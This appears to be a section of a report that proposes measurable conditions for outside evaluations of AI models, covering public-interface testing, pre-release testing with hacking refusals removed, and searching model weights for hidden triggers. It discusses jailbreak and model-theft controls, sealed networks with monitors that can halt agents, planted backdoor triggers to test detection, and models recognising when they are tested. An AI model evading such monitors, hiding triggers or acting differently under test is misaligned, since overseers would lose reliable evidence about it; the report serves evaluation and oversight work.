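A shallow evaluation can pass for a thorough one when its conditions are too vague for anyone to break. A developer that promises "appropriate vetting" and "suitable access" can always say it kept its promise. The scheme below replaces such phrases with requirements that a developer or an evaluator could be seen to fail. It covers three cases: testing a released model through its public interface, spending four weeks with an unreleased version that has reduced safeguards, and studying a model's weights on the developer's premises.

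The scheme is original to this report, though it draws on three published sets of requirements. Nobody has tried it, and its numbers are illustrative. Other numbers might work as well, but an agreement without any numbers would be hard to enforce.

### Where the requirements come from

SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, is a British specification for secure research environments. *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* (Sood, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline of 160 statements about 28 capabilities, such as managing risk, training staff and controlling who can log in. Each statement is either mandatory or optional, and the mandatory ones set a minimum standard, which the Five Safes lacks. According to DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here*, the current version also covers environments that work together. SATRE's developers encourage operators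 to evaluate themselves with a spreadsheet, which helps a conscientious operator find gaps but gives an outsider less assurance.

Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for most of the risks they identified in outside access to frontier models, and say who is responsible for each group of them. The table lists the main controls.

| Risk | Developer's responsibility | Shared with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
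| Model theft | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports; hidden marks in answers that help to trace copies | Session logs; staff screening; destruction of data afterwards |
| Capability reconstruction | Interface limited to the agreed task; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting answers to train an imitation |
| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time-limited testing; agreed way to disclose weaknesses |
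| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting; prompt reports of dangerous capabilities |
| Accidental exposure | Secure environment for handling material | Security training; notice of incidents |
| Credential compromise | Login with several proofs of identity, such as a hardware key | Security assessment of the evaluator before access; notice of breaches |
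| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Leaving checklist; search for unused accounts |

The developer alone is responsible for every technical control and shares responsibility for everything assigned to the evaluator. The list has no row for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. The list also leaves some figures for the parties to choose, such as the "pre-defined number of hours" within which evaluators must report dangerous capabilities.

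AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is a 2025 standard for external AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete and, as Charnock and colleagues note, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is a sensible aim, but a developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about what is sufficient.

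Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that other parts of AEF-1 are precise but too narrow. The checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so it misses people who have just left the developer or hope to join it. Bak-Coleman's example, which cites METR's own disclosures, is an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer was "No", which was accurate because job talks are not employment.

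AEF-1 also requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman points out that this does not expressly rule out control by a competitor, which might want a bad result. The scheme therefore rules out control by either the developer or a competitor. Its questions cover job offers and past work as well as current employment. They go back 48 months, the period that the journal PNAS uses for competing interests.

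### How the scheme works

Each requirement has a control, evidence that the control is working, and an observation that counts as failure. Doing well on other requirements does not cancel a failure. If a requirement fails before the test, the test does not start. If it fails during the test, the affected work stops until someone fixes the problem. If someone discovers the failure later, the evaluator reports it with the result.

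The scheme needs an arbiter outside both organisations to settle disagreements about whether a requirement has been met. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose such an arbiter, with binding decisions, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They also want the evaluator to write a plan before testing that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion.

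### Case one: a released model

Suppose a university group wants to know how often a chatbot writes convincing fraudulent emails. Any customer can already send it the same requests, so vetting the researchers would protect nobody. The table records that there is no vetting, following Ritchie's advice that custodians note anything they leave uncontrolled.

| Question | Control | Evidence required | What counts as failure |
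|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The evaluator registers the question, model version and dates | Time-stamped plan | The report presents an unplanned test as a planned one |
| People | No vetting; researchers declare interests from the past 48 months | Signed declarations | A declaration omits a relevant interest |
| Setting | Public interface, with an allowance of 3,000 requests | Account log | The developer suspends the account for planned activity and does not restore it within two business days |
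| Model | Public version with its usual safeguards | The same 100 prompts, sent from the registered account and an ordinary one | The number of refusals differs by 15 or more |
| Outputs | No approval needed; the developer receives any working attack 30 days before publication | Dated messages | The developer blocks the report, or the evaluator publishes an attack early |

The allowance is 3,000 requests because, as calculated earlier, that many harmless answers would rule out a harmful-answer rate above about 0.1%. A weaker claim would need fewer requests.

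The comparison between accounts checks whether the developer treats the researchers differently from its customers. A model's answers vary by chance, so the two accounts will rarely produce exactly the same number of refusals. If both accounts received the same service, a gap of 15 refusals would arise by chance in fewer than one comparison in 20. A larger set of prompts could detect a smaller difference.

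Most of these failures would make the research less reliable or prevent it. Very few would put the public at risk, because the evaluator has no more access than anybody else. A developer that applied the strictest controls to this case would gain little security and discourage useful work.

### Case two: four weeks before release

The next evaluator wants to measure whether an unreleased model can automate cyberattacks. The developer removes the model's refusals for hacking but keeps them for other dangerous subjects, and allows the evaluator some fine-tuning. The test lasts 20 business days, the usual minimum in the EU's code.

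| Question | Control | Evidence required | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The plan names the release decision that the result will inform | Approved plan; date of the decision | The developer decides on release before it receives the findings |
| People | Six vetted and trained evaluators, with no job talks or current ties to the developer or its rivals | Vetting records; weekly declarations | A seventh person uses a login, or an evaluator conceals a job offer |
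| Setting | Agents run in a sealed network with a monitor that can stop them | An outside tester tries to reach the internet before work begins | Anything in the network connects to an outside address |
| Model | Refusals off for hacking and on elsewhere; fine-tuning only on separate copies | Fingerprint of the weights; 100 prompts on each subject after every round of fine-tuning | The model refuses more than five hacking prompts, or answers five or more biology prompts that it refused before |
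| Outputs | Transcripts stay in a secure store; evaluators report urgent dangers within 24 hours; the developer has 10 business days to request cuts | Store log; a mark at every cut | A transcript appears elsewhere, or the developer removes text late or without a mark |

The model can fail in two ways. If it still refuses hacking tasks, the evaluators will underestimate what it can do. If fine-tuning also removes its refusals in biology, the evaluators have a more dangerous model than anyone approved. A program should run the biology prompts and report only the number of refusals, so that the evaluators do not see the answers.

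These checks also partly fill the gap that Hurel and colleagues leave on model manipulation. The developer deletes the fine-tuned copies after the test, and the fingerprint confirms that the original has not changed.

Whoever runs the network is responsible for sealing it, and the developer should see the outside tester's result before turning off any safeguards. Both organisations then sign a record that the test may start, so neither can later say it assumed the other had checked.

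The time limit on cuts follows the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories. The letter would allow cuts only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but it doesn't specify a number of days. Ten business days should allow a specialist to read the important transcripts, though that might be too short for thousands of pages.

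### Case three: weights on the developer's premises

In September 2026, leaders of frontier developers called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing AI development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies committed to giving these outside evaluators access like an employee's. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for the access of a highly privileged employee, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

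Deeper access may become more necessary as models learn to recognise tests. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at one of its events in May 2026 thought evaluators might therefore need to examine a model's raw reasoning and internal representations. In this example, four researchers spend eight weeks looking for hidden triggers in a model's weights.

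| Question | Control | Evidence required | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The plan sets boundaries but lets researchers add tests within them | Log of requests and replies | The developer refuses a request without giving a reason and an alternative within two business days |
| People | Four vetted researchers; nobody leads more than two assessments in a row | Staff lists from earlier assessments | The same person leads a third |
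| Setting | Offline room without personal devices; researchers' notes in a locked store | A tester tries to carry out a harmless dummy file | The file leaves the room, or the developer's staff read the notes |
| Model | Researchers can read all the weights but change only copies | Fingerprint; a copy with 10 planted triggers | The released model has a different fingerprint, or researchers find fewer than eight triggers |
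| Outputs | Someone independent of both sides checks every file, up to a total of 10 megabytes | Exit log | A file leaves unchecked or contains weights |

The planted triggers test whether the researchers could have found a real one. The arbiter would appoint a specialist to put them in a copy of the model without telling the researchers what they are. A method that detects each trigger half the time has about a 5% chance of finding eight or more out of 10. Researchers who pass could still miss a subtler trigger, but if they fail, their report of finding nothing would provide very little reassurance.

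If they fail, the researchers should report that they have too little evidence to say whether the model contains a trigger. Kalkar and colleagues consider this a valid outcome of an evaluation, partly because a developer could otherwise benefit from withholding information. Allowing this outcome also lets evaluators admit that a method did not work. The public should learn whether the obstacle was access, time or the method, since a developer can fix only some of these.

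The locked store for notes protects the evaluator's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment. It suggests placing notes in escrow with a third party and rotating evaluators so that they do not become too familiar with the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do not adequately protect evaluators' information. The developer still needs to know that the notes contain no weights, so the person who checks outgoing files would also check the notes and tell the developer only whether they passed.

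### Whether a strong control makes up for a weak one

As the earlier example of vetting and a contract showed, a second control adds nothing if the same people defeat both. Even a rare shared cause of failure can do a lot of damage. Suppose that an evaluation has three controls, each of which misses 10% of attempted breaches. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

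Now suppose that on 2% of attempts, a shared cause defeats all three controls at once. On the other 98%, they fail independently as before:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

About 21 times as many breaches succeed, although each control on its own is nearly as effective as before. Each control now misses slightly more than 10% overall because the shared cause adds to its other failures. Holding each one at exactly 10% would lower the share of breaches that succeed only slightly, to 2.05%.

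A custodian might respond by adding a fourth control that also misses 10%. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the shared cause makes that control fail too.

| Arrangement | Successful breaches per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 10 |
| Three controls with a shared cause of failure | 210 |
| A fourth control that the same cause defeats | 201 |
| A fourth control that the cause does not affect | 21 |

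The most obvious reason the controls might fail together is that one company runs them all. Under Hurel and colleagues' recommendations, a developer manages the logins, the interface and the barrier against exports. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account might be able to create a login, open the barrier and delete the record of both. The company's managers could also weaken all three controls at once to meet a launch date.

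Separate organisations can still make the same mistake. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. People who share friends and training may share assumptions about which risks matter. For example, if they all expect an agent to obey its instructions, they may approve a plan, an instruction and a network that all depend on it doing so.

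Nobody appears to have measured how often the controls on model access fail together, so the 2% is only an assumption. Rehearsals could provide a rough estimate. Suppose testers attempt 100 harmless breaches and 10 get past the vetting. If the controls fail independently, about one of those 10 should also get past the login system. If four or five do, the two controls probably have a common weakness. Testers will not think of every attack, but their results are still better evidence than a list of controls.

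The scheme allows one control to make up for another only if it would stop the same breach and would still work after the other had failed. In the first case, the public model's safeguards work the same whether or not users are vetted, so the lack of vetting is acceptable. In the second, six trustworthy evaluators do not make up for an open internet connection, because the agent can use the connection without their help. In the third, an offline room may keep the weights safe, but it does not stop a biased researcher from writing a misleading report.

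At least one barrier against each serious breach should be outside the developer's control. An outside tester checks the sealed network, and an independent person checks what leaves the offline room. Both need their own accounts and records, because if they relied on the developer's login system, a single stolen password could defeat their checks along with the other barriers.

### Time limits and new versions

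None of the five questions covers when access should begin or end. An evaluator needs a minimum amount of time, and the developer needs to know that access will stop. In the second case, if the evaluators lost three of their 20 business days because their logins did not work, and two more while the developer installed a new version, they would lose a quarter of the test. The scheme therefore counts the 20 days from when the first test runs and pauses the count whenever the developer interrupts the work. The requirement is failed if the evaluators get fewer than 20 working days or if any login still works the day after the test ends.

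Longer arrangements also need terms for renewal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends writing down the terms, duration and renewal of access, sharing them with participants and making them last several years. It found that the public record of Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents did not give the duration or renewal terms.

A multi-year agreement could also make evaluators less afraid of losing future work. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The scheme could require a developer to agree to the next assessment before it sees the results of the current one. Cancelling the next assessment without the arbiter's approval would then count as a failure. Some pressure would remain, because the developer would still decide whether to renew at the end of the agreement.

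The model may change even if the people and the setting stay the same. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators should tie each finding to a particular version of the model and reassess it when the developer releases an update or changes the technology around the model. Giving the model a new tool can matter as much as changing its weights, because a model that could only describe an attack may then be able to carry it out.

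Repeating a four-week test after every small update would be impractical. The evaluator could keep 200 unpublished tasks and run them on each new version. If the success rate moved from 60% to 70%, the change would probably not be due to chance, and the evaluator would repeat the full test. The tasks could miss a smaller change, and they cover only dangers the evaluator already knew to look for. Any change to the safeguards or tools should therefore prompt a review, even if the score stays the same. The developer fails the requirement if it quotes an old result for a new, unchecked version.

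### Incidents and appeals

SATRE requires secure environments to report incidents and near misses publicly, a requirement its developers added after workshops with the public. Near misses matter because an evaluation may have avoided harm only by luck. For example, the network has failed if a monitor stops an agent seconds before it sends a malicious file, even though nobody was harmed.

Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting incidents in which people misuse or exploit models. Under the scheme, whichever organisation discovers an incident must tell the other within 24 hours and the arbiter within three days. A public summary must follow within 90 days, without details that would help an attacker. The requirement is not met if the arbiter finds an unreported event in the logs. An organisation with no reported incidents would not automatically receive a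 better rating, because it might have poor monitoring.

Evaluators also need somewhere to appeal when a developer refuses access. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a company that objects to a request should propose an alternative and that, if the two sides still disagree, the arbitration authority should decide. Because the test lasts only four weeks, the scheme gives the developer two business days to reply and the arbiter three days to decide. This time doesn't count toward the four weeks, and the requirement fails if there is no decision after five days.

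If the developer suspends access because it suspects misuse, the arbiter reviews the suspension on the same timetable. A hearing may involve secrets that the evaluator has no right to see, so the arbiter needs staff with suitable clearance. The report should state what the evaluator asked for, what it received and how this affected the conclusions, even if the arbiter sided with the developer.

For now, an arbiter's authority would have to come mainly from a contract. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets the state recognise independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that needs an audit has a stronger reason to agree terms with an evaluator, although it may still prefer one who asks for less.

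### The cost of refusing

Australia's data custodians could refuse a sound project with little harm to themselves, and an AI developer is in a similar position. To refuse a test under the scheme, the developer must write down both what the test might have discovered and what might go wrong. The developer fails this requirement if it lists only the security risks.

An invented example shows how the two could be compared. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous capability its staff have missed. If it does, an outside test would have a 70% chance of finding the capability, and the developer would then fix it. Refusing the test therefore carries a 3.5% chance of leaving a dangerous capability in place that the test would have caught.

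On the other side, suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody attempts a breach during the test. If 2.1% of attempts succeed, as with the three controls that share a cause of failure, the chance of a successful breach is

0.01 × 0.021 = 0.00021, or about 0.02%

On these figures, refusal is safer only if a breach would do about 167 times as much harm as the missed capability. A developer might believe this about stolen weights, which other people could use for years, but it would be harder to believe about a few thousand queries to a model already on sale.

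Every figure in this calculation is a guess, and a cautious developer could choose others. If it thought an attempted breach was certain, for instance, the ratio would fall from 167 to less than two. Writing the guesses down lets the arbiter see which one the refusal depends on and ask for evidence about it. The arbiter can also ask whether a less risky version of the test would answer most of the question. If the refusal stands, the developer should say publicly which capability nobody outside the company has tested.
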